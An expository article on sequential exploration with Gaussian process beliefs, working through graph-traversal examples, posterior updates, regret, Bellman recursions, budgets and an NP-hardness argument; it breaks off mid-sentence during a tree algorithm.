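# Sequential exploration with Gaussian process beliefs about rewards and costs

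## Gaussian process beliefs and the choice between learning and earning

Sequential exploration is the problem of choosing a series of actions without knowing in advance the reward or cost of each. For example, a company may be deciding where to drill next, or a robot which room to enter. Each action yields a payoff and evidence about actions the agent has not tried, but the action with the highest immediate payoff may provide very little evidence.

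Suppose a company has money for two wells. Any well in field A brings 10. All wells in field B bring the same amount, either 3 or 15, and the company thinks the two equally likely, so its estimate for B is 9. If it could afford only one well, it should drill in A. With two, drilling both in A brings 20. If it starts in B, the first well brings 9 on average and shows the company what every well in B brings. It then drills in B again if that amount is 15 and moves to A if it is 3, so the second well brings 12.5 on average, for an expected total of 21.5. Starting in B is better because the expected gain of 2.5 on the second well exceeds the expected loss of 1 on the first.

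*Bayesian Graph Traversal* (Caballero, Jenkins and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of this problem in which the agent also has to travel. In one case, police in a hostage standoff send a drone into a compound of three buildings. The police have the blueprints but do not know how the criminals have arranged the rooms. A first visit to a room yields information, and every flight between rooms risks detection. The nearest room may offer the largest immediate gain, but a look into another building might show where the drone should spend the rest of its flight.

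An agent exploits when it takes the action that looks best on present evidence, and explores when it takes an action for what it may reveal. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, describe this choice in the laboratory, where a chemist can refine a recipe that already works or try a region nobody has tested. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give the example of finding the hottest spots in a building by switching on battery-powered sensors one at a time. Only exploring or only exploiting works poorly here. An agent that always picks the most uncertain location maps the cold corners as carefully as the warm ones, while an agent that always picks the highest current estimate tends to settle on a minor warm patch.

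### What the agent is trying to maximise

Saying how much exploration is right requires a standard, and the usual one is expected utility: the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the action. In symbols,

$$EU(A)=\sum_{o}P_A(o)\,U(o).$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who thinks the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 otherwise, for an expected value of 4, so the walker should take it. These probabilities are usually degrees of belief, as they are throughout the theory of sequential exploration, where the agent maximises average value over what it thinks might be true.

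Caballero and colleagues treat utility as net gain, or rewards collected minus costs incurred. An agent with this utility is risk-neutral, so a site with an uncertain reward has the same immediate value as a site with a certain reward equal to the uncertain one's average. Uncertainty matters to the agent only because resolving it may improve later choices.

An agent that acts repeatedly needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every belief state. The belief state is everything the next decision depends on, namely where the agent is, what it has visited and what it has observed. "Start in B, stay if it pays 15, otherwise move to A" is a policy, whereas "Drill in B twice" is a fixed plan worth only 18. In *Adversarial Graph Traversal*, a follow-up to the drone paper, Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues (2026) prove that if a traveller searches sensibly, adapting the route to observations has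 at least as high an expected net gain as fixing it at the outset, whatever the traveller's beliefs about rewards and costs.

### A belief about a whole function

In the drilling example, the company started with a prior, its probabilities before any observation (half for 3, half for 15), and updated it to a posterior, its probabilities after drilling one well. Real problems have many sites that resemble one another to different degrees, so the agent needs a prior that lets a reading at one site shift its estimates at the others according to how similar they are. A Gaussian process can serve as this prior. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal.

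A mean function $m(x)$ and a kernel $k(x,x')$ completely specify a Gaussian process. The mean function gives the agent's estimate at each point $x$ before it has observed anything. The kernel gives the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$, and so determines how much an unexpected value at one point should change the estimate at the other. A point can be a set of features rather than a physical location. Caballero and colleagues describe each node of their graph by two features, its number of connections and the average number its neighbours have, and they treat the reward as an unknown function of those features. They model edge costs with a second, independent Gaussian process. This keeps the algebra simple, but it prevents the agent from using a node's reward to learn about the costs of nearby edges.

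The most common kernel is the squared-exponential, also called the radial basis function kernel:

$$k(x,x')=\sigma_f^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ is the agent's prior uncertainty about the value at any single point. The length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the correlation between the values at two points falls with distance. The correlation is about 0.61 at one length scale, 0.14 at two, and 0.01 at three. Functions drawn from this prior are very smooth. The Matérn family of kernels, which Yu and colleagues also describe, has an extra parameter that allows rougher functions.

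Now let the agent observe the exact values $\mathbf f=(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$ at $n$ points. Its posterior is again a Gaussian process, and at any point $x$ the posterior mean and variance are

$$\mu_n(x)=m(x)+\mathbf k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}(\mathbf f-\mathbf m),$$

$$\sigma_n^2(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf k(x).$$

The vector $\mathbf m$ lists the prior means at the observed points, so $\mathbf f-\mathbf m$ lists how far each observed value was from its prior mean. The vector $\mathbf k(x)$ holds the covariances between $x$ and each observed point, and the matrix $K$ holds the covariances among the observed points. Multiplying by $K^{-1}$ stops the agent from counting the same evidence twice when two observed points lie close together. The new estimate is the old one plus a weighted sum of the differences in $\mathbf f-\mathbf m$, and the new variance is the old one minus the uncertainty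 removed by the observations.

Often the agent sees only $y_i=f(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$, where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and normal with variance $\sigma^2$. The formulas then change in one place, with $K+\sigma^2I$ standing where $K$ stood ($I$ is the identity matrix) and the readings $\mathbf y$ replacing $\mathbf f$:

$$\mu_n(x)=m(x)+\mathbf k(x)^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}(\mathbf y-\mathbf m),$$

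$$\sigma_n^2(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf k(x)^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathbf k(x).$$

The added noise term reduces the weight on every surprise and leaves some uncertainty even at points the agent has already sampled. Caballero and colleagues use the noise-free version, in which a traveller who has crossed an edge knows its cost from then on.

### One update by hand

In the five-node example in *Bayesian Graph Traversal*, the prior mean reward is 63.26 at every node. Let the length scale and the signal variance both be 1. The traveller visits a node with features (5, 4.33) and observes a reward of 74.78, which is 11.52 above the prior mean.

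Consider an unvisited node with features (4, 4.40). Its squared distance from the visited node is $1^2+0.07^2=1.0049$, so the correlation is $\exp(-1.0049/2)\approx0.605$. With one observation and unit variance the matrix $K$ is just the number 1, and the update reduces to multiplying the surprise by the correlation:

$$63.26+0.605\times11.52\approx70.2.$$

The variance at (4, 4.40) falls from 1 to $1-0.605^2\approx0.63$. A node with features (3, 4.00) is further away, at a squared distance of 4.109. Its correlation is about 0.13, so its new estimate is about 64.7 and its new variance about 0.98. The traveller has learned a fair amount about the similar node but almost nothing about the dissimilar one. If the reading had carried noise of variance 1, the single entry of $K+\sigma^2I$ would have been 2, so every weight would have halved and the estimate for (4, 4.40) would have risen only to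 66.7.

A second observation shows how the matrix changes the weights. Suppose the traveller next visits (4, 4.40) and receives 61.36, its true reward in the example. The estimate for (3, 4.00) drops to about 58.0, well below the prior mean, although one of the two readings was far above that mean and the other only slightly below it. This happens because the weight on the first surprise has changed sign, from 0.13 to about −0.33. In effect, the posterior continues the downward slope between the two visited nodes. The true reward at (3, 4.00) is 44.00, so the estimate moves in the right direction but is still about 14 too high.

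The variance formula does not contain the observed rewards $\mathbf f$, so for a given kernel, with or without noise, the agent's uncertainty depends only on where it has looked. An agent that cared only about reducing variance could therefore plan its whole route before taking any readings. Srinivas and colleagues count this against pure exploration, because such a plan ignores the readings, which reveal where the high values are. The variance also does not reflect evidence that the prior is wrong. The reward of 74.78 was more than eleven prior standard deviations above the expected 63.26, which is a strong reason to doubt the prior, yet the variances fell by exactly as much as they would have if the reward had been 63.26.

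### When the kernel is wrong

The same single observation leads to very different beliefs under different length scales. In this table the signal variance stays at 1.

| Length scale | Estimate at (4, 4.40); truth 61.36 | Variance | Estimate at (3, 4.00); truth 44.00 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 63.3 | 1.00 | 63.3 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 70.2 | 0.63 | 64.7 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 74.2 | 0.11 | 72.4 | 0.37 |

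With a length scale of 0.3, the agent generalises too little and learns nothing from the visit about any other node. With a length scale of 3, it generalises too much. It predicts 72.4 for a node worth 44 and is more certain of this value than it was of its prior estimate.

In the noise-free formula, a poorly chosen signal variance distorts the posterior uncertainty but leaves the estimates unchanged, because it multiplies $\mathbf k(x)$ and $K$ alike and so cancels out of the posterior mean. With a length scale and signal variance of 1, the estimate of 70.2 misses the true reward by about eleven posterior standard deviations, and the estimate of 64.7 by about twenty-one. The five true rewards in the example have a variance of roughly 129. With that value as the signal variance, the same two errors are about 1.0 and 1.8 standard deviations, which is unremarkable. The change makes no difference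 to a traveller who looks only at posterior means, but it affects the size of the bonus that upper-confidence rules add for uncertainty.

These failures occur in working systems. *ALABI* (2026), a method for approximating expensive statistical models, compares a Gaussian process whose length scales settled between about 1.6 and 3.2 with one confined to length scales below 0.01. In the confined version, the plausible functions oscillate wildly, the uncertainty bands widen and the mean departs from the true curve. *GPRidge* (2026), which searches for low-energy paths between arrangements of a molecule, encounters variance that is too high in some cases and too low in others. In the first case, the variance at a new point stays at its prior level, so the search treats near-copies of old measurements as informative. In the second, the variance collapses around a nearly flat estimate, and the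 search reaches a wrong answer with high confidence.

The standard remedy is to fit the length scale and variances to the data, choosing the values that make the observations so far most probable. Yu and colleagues recommend this, or averaging over many plausible values when data are scarce. An explorer has little data at the start, so the fit can be badly wrong. *GPRidge* describes an extreme case in which noise-free observations all sit the same distance from the prior mean and the best-fitting length scale is infinite. To avoid this, it uses a prior that keeps the length scale near the spread of the measurements already taken.

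Exploration makes miscalibration worse in a way that ordinary prediction does not, because the agent's beliefs determine which data it collects. Li and Luo (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, argue that a wrong length scale, smoothness or noise level can make the agent overconfident in the region that guides its next decision. They illustrate this with a wavy one-dimensional function whose two highest peaks reach 0.93. The agent samples wherever an improvement on its best value looks most probable. With the ordinary posterior, its best value after ten rounds was about 0.82. When Li and Luo gave each observation a tenth of its usual weight, equivalent to multiplying the assumed noise variance by ten, the agent reached the top of a peak in the same number of rounds. The example covers only one function and one set of starting points, and their theory also shows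 that discounting the data too heavily has its own drawbacks. Still, the mechanism is clear. An agent that is too sure of a mediocre region keeps sampling there and never collects the evidence that would correct its beliefs.

### Expected utility and regret

An agent with a bad prior can be doing very well by its own reckoning. Measuring how well it really does takes a quantity that refers to the true function, and the usual one is regret. If $x^*$ is the best action and the agent takes $x_t$ in round $t$, Srinivas and colleagues define its regret in that round and its cumulative regret after $T$ rounds as

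$$r_t=f(x^*)-f(x_t),\qquad R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t.$$

An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret $R_T/T$ tends to zero. The agent never learns $R_T$ or $R_T/T$, because computing them requires knowing the best action's value.

Treat the nodes of the worked example as options the agent could choose again and again. The best pays 74.78. Choosing (4, 4.40) has a true regret of 13.42 each time, while the agent's posterior after its first observation puts the loss at only 4.6. (In the traveller's problem itself a node pays once, so a more natural yardstick is a clairvoyant who knows every reward and cost in advance.)

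When the true function is a draw from the agent's prior, the two standards favour the same policy. Expected regret is then $T$ times the expected value of the best action, which no policy can affect, minus the expected total reward, so a policy that maximises expected reward also minimises expected regret. The standards diverge when the prior is wrong. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example. Safe options succeed half the time. Risky options succeed either three-quarters or one-quarter of the time, and there is a good chance that at least one of them is the better kind. The agent's prior, however, gives each risky option only a $1/T^2$ probability of being the better kind. The agent follows Thompson sampling, a rule that draws one possible world from the posterior and takes the action that would be best in it, so it almost never tries a risky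 option. Its expected regret under its own prior is close to zero, but whenever a good risky option exists, it loses about a quarter of a success per round for as long as it plays.

The reward an agent can lose by using a wrong prior depends on how wrong the prior is and how long the agent acts. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) proves that Thompson sampling with a wrong prior earns a total reward within about $H^2\epsilon$ of what it would earn with the right prior, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $H$ is the number of rounds and $\epsilon$ is the total-variation distance between the priors, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. For a fixed $\epsilon$, ten times as many rounds makes this bound a hundred times larger, though actual losses may be far smaller than the bound.

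Banks and colleagues prove that the adaptive traveller has an advantage over a fixed route for any beliefs, but this too is an advantage in expectation under those beliefs. To test what happens when the beliefs are wrong, they simulated travellers on 100 random grids of 36 nodes, with prior means that were accurate, 10 per cent too low or 10 per cent too high. With no opponent interfering, the pessimists earned less than the other two groups. A plausible reason is that travellers stop once further travel looks unprofitable, so pessimists may stop before they see evidence that their prior is wrong, whereas optimists continue and discover their error. Over the whole experiment, however, the choice of search rule explained far more of the variation in earnings than the error in the prior did.

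## The problem stated formally

Caballero and colleagues place the traveller on an undirected graph $\mathcal G=(\mathcal N,\mathcal E)$ with node set $\mathcal N$ and edge set $\mathcal E$. The traveller knows the whole graph and starts at node $i_0$. The first visit to node $j$ brings a reward $r(\mathbf y_j)$, and later visits bring nothing. Crossing edge $e$ costs $c(\mathbf x_e)$ every time, in either direction. The traveller knows the feature vectors $\mathbf y_j$ and $\mathbf x_e$ in advance but not the functions $r$ and $c$, and has independent Gaussian process priors over the two functions. The traveller makes decisions at times $0,1,\dots,T$ and can always stay put, because each node has a zero-cost edge to itself.

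The graph limits what the traveller can learn as well as the rewards it can collect. The traveller sees a node's reward only by walking there, and incurs the cost of every edge on the way. In most uses of Gaussian processes for search, by contrast, the agent can sample any point.

### From one decision to the next

The belief state $S_t$ at time $t$ consists of the traveller's current node $i_t$, the list $\mathcal I_t$ of visited nodes, and two records of past readings. The record $\mathcal C_t$ pairs the features of each edge crossed so far with its cost, and $\mathcal R_t$ pairs the features of each visited node with its reward. Together with the priors, these records determine the posterior mean and variance of every cost and reward. The list of visited nodes is needed because two nodes can have identical features and therefore identical rewards, in which case $\mathcal R_t$ does not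 identify which node's reward has already been collected.

The traveller chooses a node $j_t$ from the neighbours $\mathcal N(i_t)$ of the current node, or stays by choosing $i_t$. A first visit reveals both the node's reward and the cost of the edge $e_t=(i_t,j_t)$. Returning to a visited node by a new edge reveals only the edge's cost, and recrossing an edge already crossed reveals nothing. In the next state $S_{t+1}$, the position is $j_t$, the visited list includes $j_t$, and any new readings have been added to $\mathcal C_t$ and $\mathcal R_t$.

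A move to node $j$ along edge $e$ brings a net gain of

$$g(S_t,j)=\begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j=i_t,\\ -c(\mathbf x_e) & \text{if } j \text{ is an old node other than } i_t,\\ r(\mathbf y_j)-c(\mathbf x_e) & \text{if } j \text{ is new.}\end{cases}$$

A policy $\pi$ assigns a move $J^\pi(S_t)$ to every belief state, and the traveller wants the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} g\big(S_t,J^\pi(S_t)\big)\right].$$

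The expectation uses the traveller's own beliefs. In their experiments, Caballero and colleagues set $T=500$ so that the horizon would not limit the traveller.

### The Bellman recursion

Let $V_t(S)$ be the expected net gain, from time $t$ onwards, of a traveller who is in belief state $S$ and acts optimally from there. Nothing happens after the last decision, so $V_{T+1}=0$. At every earlier time,

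$$V_t(S_t)=\max\left\{0,\;\max_{j\in\mathcal N(i_t)}\mathbb E\big[g(S_t,j)+V_{t+1}(S_{t+1})\,\big|\,S_t\big]\right\}.$$

This is a Bellman recursion. The 0 is the value of stopping. The traveller could also wait a turn before moving, but waiting brings neither reward nor information, so the traveller loses nothing by making the same move at once. In principle, working backwards from $T$ gives the best action in every belief state.

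Brown and Smith (2013), in *Optimal Sequential Exploration*, use the same structure for a company with one drilling rig in the North Sea. After each well, the company can quit and receive 0 or drill another. Instead of a fixed horizon, they use a discount factor, multiplying the value of the next state by 0.98 for each period of drilling because money earned later is worth less.

For a move to an unvisited node $j$ along edge $e$, the expectation in the recursion is

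$$\mu_r(\mathbf y_j)-\mu_c(\mathbf x_e)+\iint V_{t+1}\big(S_{t+1}(\rho,\kappa)\big)\,p(\rho)\,p(\kappa)\,d\rho\,d\kappa.$$

The first two terms are the posterior means of the reward and the cost. In the integral, $\rho$ is a reward the traveller might find, $\kappa$ is a cost the traveller might incur, and $p(\rho)$ and $p(\kappa)$ are their normal densities under the current beliefs. If the traveller has already crossed another edge with the same features, $\kappa$ is the known cost. The immediate gain depends only on the means, but the value of the next belief state depends on the observed reward and cost, because they will shift the estimates for similar nodes and edges and may change the next move. The traveller cannot know these values before moving, but can work out the best response to each possible pair and average the results.

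A small case shows what the averaging does. Two unvisited nodes, A and B, lie in a row beyond the traveller's position. They have the same features, so they pay the same unknown reward, which the traveller believes to be normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 4. The traveller knows that each crossing costs 6 and has two decisions left. Walking to A loses 1 on average, and so does walking on to B, so the best fixed plan is to stay at home. But a visit to A reveals what B pays, and the traveller will go on only if that is more than 6. The second step is therefore worth

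$$\mathbb E[\max(0,\,r-6)]\approx1.15,$$

and moving to A is worth about $-1+1.15=0.15$. The traveller should go. Had the standard deviation been 3, the second step would have been worth only 0.76 and the traveller should have stayed. A planner who replaced the unknown reading by its mean of 5 would value the second step at 0 and stay in both cases.

*Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (2016) calls a plan open-loop if it ignores future readings and closed-loop if it uses them to make later choices. The Bellman recursion defines the best closed-loop policy, but that policy is hard to compute because every possible reading leads to a different belief state with its own maximization problem.

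### The five-node map

Caballero and colleagues illustrate the problem on a map small enough to solve by hand for a clairvoyant. The traveller starts at node 1.

| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | (3, 3) | (2, 0) | (10, 7) | (0, 2) | (8, 1) |
| Features | (5, 4.33) | (4, 4.40) | (5, 4.33) | (3, 4.00) | (4, 4.40) |
| Reward | 0 | 61.36 | 74.78 | 44.00 | 61.36 |

A node's first feature is its number of connections, including a zero-cost edge to itself. Its second feature is the average number of connections among its neighbours. Eight edges join the nodes to one another, and the cost of each is the straight-line distance between its ends. Node 4 has no edge to node 2 or node 5.

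| Edge | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–5 | 2–3 | 2–5 | 3–4 | 3–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 3.16 | 8.06 | 3.16 | 5.38 | 10.63 | 6.08 | 11.18 | 6.32 |

The clairvoyant's best walk is 1-4-1-2-5-3. Its net gain, move by move, is

$$(44.00-3.16)-3.16+(61.36-3.16)+(61.36-6.08)+(74.78-6.32)=219.62.$$

Caballero and colleagues report 219.60, and the difference is due to rounding in the tables. No policy can do better on this map than the clairvoyant, because the clairvoyant could always copy that policy's walk. The return from node 4 to node 1 yields no reward, but the best walk includes it because the traveller would otherwise have to use the long edge between nodes 3 and 4. The best walk that visits every node exactly once is worth almost 5 less.

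The zero at node 1 is a convention, and the traveller does not treat it as an observation of the reward function. The function's value there is 74.78, the same as at node 3, because the two nodes have the same features. Nodes 2 and 5 also share their features, so visiting one reveals the other's exact reward. An edge's features are the coordinates of its two ends. With a length scale of 1, even the most similar pair of edges, 1–2 and 1–4, has a correlation of only about 0.02, so the traveller learns almost nothing about the cost of one edge by crossing another.

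The prior means are 63.26 for rewards and 6.75 for costs, which are the true averages. This gives the traveller an advantage, since a real explorer would rarely know the averages in advance. It also makes almost any step to a new node look profitable from the start. On this map, a rule can lose at least 37 by never reaching a node, but much less by reaching the nodes in a poor order, so the map tests route planning more than learning.

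### Options that pay again

In a bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines, the agent can choose any option at any time, and each choice gives a new reward, even if the agent has chosen that option before. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* gives the recursion for machines that either pay or do not. The agent has no position and uses nothing up, so the belief state only needs to record how often the agent has tried each machine and how often that machine paid.

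A traveller who finds a reward of 74.78 at a node cannot collect it twice, so the reading helps only with choices about other nodes. With slot machines, a reading also helps with later choices of the same machine, because the agent can keep playing a good one. If the kernel gave different nodes no correlation, the traveller would learn nothing useful from rewards, and the only useful discovery would be the cost of the way back. Brown and Smith's wells are closer to the traveller's nodes than to slot machines, because the company drills each well once and the result is useful for updating the odds at neighbouring sites. But the rig can go to any undrilled site, at a drilling cost that does not depend on where it was before.

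Bayesian optimisation searches for the highest point of an unknown function by evaluating it at a series of chosen points. It, too, normally lets the agent evaluate any point next. *Transition Constrained Bayesian Optimization via Markov Decision Processes* (Folch, Shafei and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Its examples include a vehicle that looks for pollution while following a river's current, and a chemical reactor whose settings the operator can change only slowly. As on the traveller's graph, a point that is unattractive in itself can then be worth visiting because it leads somewhere better.

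### Subtracted costs, movement costs and budgets

*The Traveling Bandit* (Chen and Al Kontar, 2024) studies movement costs, which depend on the move between two options rather than on a single option. In its example of a 3D printer, the time needed to set a new temperature depends on the previous one. The traveller's edge costs are also movement costs, but the traveller has to learn them, whereas Chen and Al Kontar's agent knows the cost of every move. Their agent can also earn from the same point repeatedly, so once it has found the best point it can stay there and earn every round with no movement cost, while the traveller has to keep moving to earn anything.

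The problem can either subtract the agent's costs from its rewards or limit its costs. *Complexity and approximation for Traveling Salesman Problems with profits*, by Angelelli, Bazgan and colleagues, defines the main versions for a salesman who knows all profits and travel times and must return home. The profitable tour problem maximises profit minus travel time. The orienteering problem maximises profit subject to a limit on travel time, and the prize-collecting problem minimises travel time subject to a minimum profit. A clairvoyant on the traveller's graph faces the profitable tour problem without the return journey.

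*A survey of the orienteering problem* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists tourism, urban logistics and drone routing among the uses of the budgeted version. When the data are uncertain, the solution may be a policy instead of a fixed route. *The Sea Exploration Problem* (Pedroso, Kramer and Zhang, 2018) combines a budget with Gaussian process beliefs. A ship has limited time to probe the seafloor, and each location's score depends on a Gaussian process estimate of the resources there, so the scores are correlated.

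Under a distance budget, the best route can change abruptly as the limit increases. Suppose a clairvoyant on the five-node map has no travel costs but can cover a distance of at most 10. The best walk is 1-2-5, which collects 122.72. With a limit of 12, the best walk is 1-5-3, which omits node 2 and collects 136.14.

The two treatments of cost are equivalent in some cases. Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* for a problem where the options are independent, the agent receives only the best reward it samples, and the expected total cost is limited. For some multiplier $\lambda$, the agent can ignore the limit, subtract $\lambda$ times each cost from its reward, and still act optimally with a suitable tie-breaking rule. A larger $\lambda$ corresponds to a smaller budget.

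A strict limit on distance cannot always be replaced by a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of distance. On the five-node map, as $\lambda$ rises, the clairvoyant's best walk shrinks from 1-4-1-2-5-3 to 1-2-5-3 at about $\lambda = 7$, to 1-2 at about 11, and to staying at home at about 19.4. No value of $\lambda$ makes the best walk 1-2-5 or 1-5-3, which are the best walks under limits of 10 and 12 respectively.

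Budgets also change the effect of uncertainty about costs. In *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs* (2021), an evaluation counts only if its cost fits within the remaining budget. Its immediate value, looking one step ahead, is the expected improvement on the best result so far multiplied by the probability that the cost fits. Two evaluations with the same average cost can therefore have different immediate values, whereas they would have the same immediate value for the traveller, who subtracts costs.

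### When only the final choice pays

Someone testing recipes for a new alloy may not care how the trial batches turn out, as long as one of them is good. Bayesian optimisation usually measures success in such cases by simple regret, the gap between the best possible value and the best value the agent has found. When evaluations cost money, Xie and colleagues have the agent maximise

$$\mathbb E\left[\max_{1\le t\le n} f(x_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{n}c(x_t)\right],$$

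where $n$ is the number of evaluations before the agent stops. The traveller's objective has a sum of rewards where this one has a maximum. On the five-node map, a clairvoyant who could keep only the best reward would walk straight to node 3 and stop, for a net gain of $74.78-8.06=66.72$.

Uncertainty can make an option more valuable when the agent's payoff is the maximum of its results. Suppose the agent's best result so far is 60, and a new option has an expected value of 55 with a standard deviation of 10. The agent can keep the 60 if the new result is lower, so trying the option improves the final outcome by about 2 on average. If the option were certain to yield 55, trying it would be pointless. For the traveller, the expected immediate gain is 55 before costs in both cases.

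Deciding when to stop is central, because another evaluation is worthwhile only if it improves the best result by more than it costs. In *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025) judge stopping rules by simple regret plus the total cost of the evaluations.

In *Informative Path Planning in Random Fields via Mixed Integer Programming* (2022), the agent looks for a path of limited length that minimizes the weighted estimation error at a set of target points. That error is the posterior variance, so adapting the path to the readings brings no advantage when the kernel is known.

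### What the utility and the priors leave out

An additive utility makes the reward at one node independent of which others the traveller has visited. This assumption fits poorly with the drone case in *Bayesian Graph Traversal*, where the reward is information. Two rooms may each be worth inspecting alone, but the second may add little once the police have seen the first. *Informative Path Planning in Random Fields* avoids this problem by defining the reward on the whole set of visited places. Detection risk is not additive either. Once the criminals spot the drone, the police lose the element of surprise, so a second sighting does less harm.

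The belief state $S_t$ does not include the traveller's net gain so far. Because the traveller is risk neutral, that total does not affect which choices have the highest expected future gain. The state would have to include it if the traveller's appetite for risk depended on past earnings.

*A note on optimal experimentation under risk aversion* (Keller and colleagues, 2018) shows that risk aversion can increase exploration. In a problem with two slot machines, a more risk-averse agent may be more willing to play the risky one, because the information reduces the risk in later rounds. Risk aversion is therefore not simply a penalty on uncertain actions. *Optimal Sequential Exploration* (Bickel and Smith, 2006), which predates Brown and Smith's paper of the same main title, studies how risk aversion affects drilling strategies when the results of different wells depend on one another.

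Independence between rewards and costs does not affect the expected gain of a single move for given posterior means, since that is a difference of two means whatever their correlation. It does affect the variance, which in general is

$$\operatorname{Var}(r-c)=\sigma_r^2+\sigma_c^2-2\operatorname{Cov}(r,c).$$

The independent model sets the last term to zero. If the criminals watch the rooms with the most information most closely, rewards and costs rise together, and the model overstates the uncertainty about net gain, along with any upper-confidence bonus based on it. Finding a rich room should also raise the estimated danger of flying to similar ones, but in this model it does not.

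Normal beliefs also assign some probability to negative costs. This hardly matters on the five-node map, because with a signal variance of 1 the mean cost is 6.75 standard deviations above zero. Under a wider prior, an untried edge could appear to have a negative cost. *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization* rules out negative costs by placing the Gaussian process on the logarithm of the cost.

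## Why the best policy cannot be computed in general

Solving the Bellman recursion requires considering every route the traveller might take and every reading it might get on the way. There can be too many routes to consider even for a clairvoyant, who has nothing to learn. There can also be too many possible readings, even when the traveller has only a few routes.

### Finding the best walk on a known map

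Suppose a clairvoyant wants to visit 20 nodes and can travel directly between any two. There are 20! possible orders, or about $2.4\times10^{18}$. A method from the 1960s avoids checking most of them. *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (Nederlof, 2026) describes it for the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest round trip through $n$ cities. The method takes about $2^n n^2$ steps instead of $n!$, because for each set of cities visited so far and each last city, it keeps only the shortest route.

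The same idea works for the clairvoyant. Let $d(i,j)$ be the cost of the cheapest walk from $i$ to $j$, and let $C(S,j)$ be the lowest cost of leaving the start, visiting every node in a set $S$ and ending at node $j$ in $S$. If $S$ contains only $j$, this is the cost of the cheapest walk from the start to $j$. For larger sets,

$$C(S,j)=\min_{i\in S\setminus\{j\}}\big[C(S\setminus\{j\},i)+d(i,j)\big].$$

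The best net gain is the largest value of $\sum_{i\in S}r_i-C(S,j)$ over all sets $S$ and last nodes $j$, or 0 if no trip is profitable. With 20 nodes, finding it takes about 400 million steps, which a machine doing a billion steps a second finishes in under half a second. With 60 nodes, it takes about $4\times10^{21}$ steps, and the same machine would need some 130,000 years.

Complexity theory can help determine whether a cleverer method could avoid this growth. An algorithm is efficient if its worst-case running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have efficient algorithms. The class NP contains those in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP.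 Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do, no NP-complete problem has an efficient algorithm.

Deciding whether a graph has a Hamiltonian path, meaning a path that visits every node exactly once, is NP-complete. In their preprint, Caballero and colleagues try to convert this problem into the clairvoyant's. They take any graph with $n$ nodes and add a start node, joined to all the others by edges of cost 0. The original edges have cost 1, the original nodes have reward 2 and the start node has reward 0. A clairvoyant who follows a Hamiltonian path collects a reward of $2n$ and incurs a cost of $n-1$, for a net gain of $n+1$. They then assert that only a Hamiltonian path can earn $n+1$, on the grounds that any walk that revisits a node earns less.

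That step fails because the free edges work in both directions. The clairvoyant can return to the start for free after visiting each node, and so collect all $2n$ whether or not the graph has a Hamiltonian path. For example, a star with a centre and three leaves has no Hamiltonian path, because a path through the centre can reach only two of the leaves. The target is 5, but the clairvoyant can earn 8. Requiring exactly 5 does not help either, since the clairvoyant can earn $6-1=5$ by going from the start to a leaf, crossing to the centre at a cost of 1, returning to the start and visiting another leaf.

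A small change repairs the proof. Let the new edges cost 1 as well, and ask whether the clairvoyant can achieve a net gain of $n$. A walk that crosses $L$ edges and reaches $k$ new nodes earns $2k-L$. Each new node takes at least one crossing, so $L\ge k$ and

$$2k-L\le k\le n.$$

A walk can earn $n$ only if $k$ and $L$ both equal $n$, so that every crossing reaches a new node. Such a walk never returns to the start, and after its first step it is a Hamiltonian path in the original graph. Conversely, if the original graph has a Hamiltonian path, a walk that steps from the start to one end of that path and then follows it earns exactly $n$. The star, where $n=4$, has no Hamiltonian path, and its best walk earns 3. An efficient algorithm for the clairvoyant's problem would therefore detect Hamiltonian paths efficiently, so the problem is NP-hard.

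The result also holds for a traveller with Gaussian process beliefs. If the prior variance is zero, the traveller is certain that the prior means are the true values and faces the same problem as the clairvoyant. The repaired construction needs only constant prior means, 2 for rewards and 1 for costs. Caballero and colleagues also use constant means on their five-node map.

The argument also works when the traveller has a little uncertainty, and so has something to learn by exploring. All net gains in the construction are whole numbers, so the best walk earns either $n$ or at most $n-1$. If the variances are small enough for the size of the graph, learning adds less than half a unit to the value of the best policy, and one can still tell from that value whether a Hamiltonian path exists.

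NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and some large maps are easy. Caballero and colleagues suggest that efficient algorithms may exist for graphs without cycles. One does, and it is short. Treat the start as the root of a tree. Let $R(v)$ be the most the clairvoyant can earn below node $v$ before returning to $v$, and let $Q(v)$ be the most it can earn there if it may stop anywhere. A round trip to a child $u$, which has reward $r_u$ and lies across an edge of cost $c_u$, is worth

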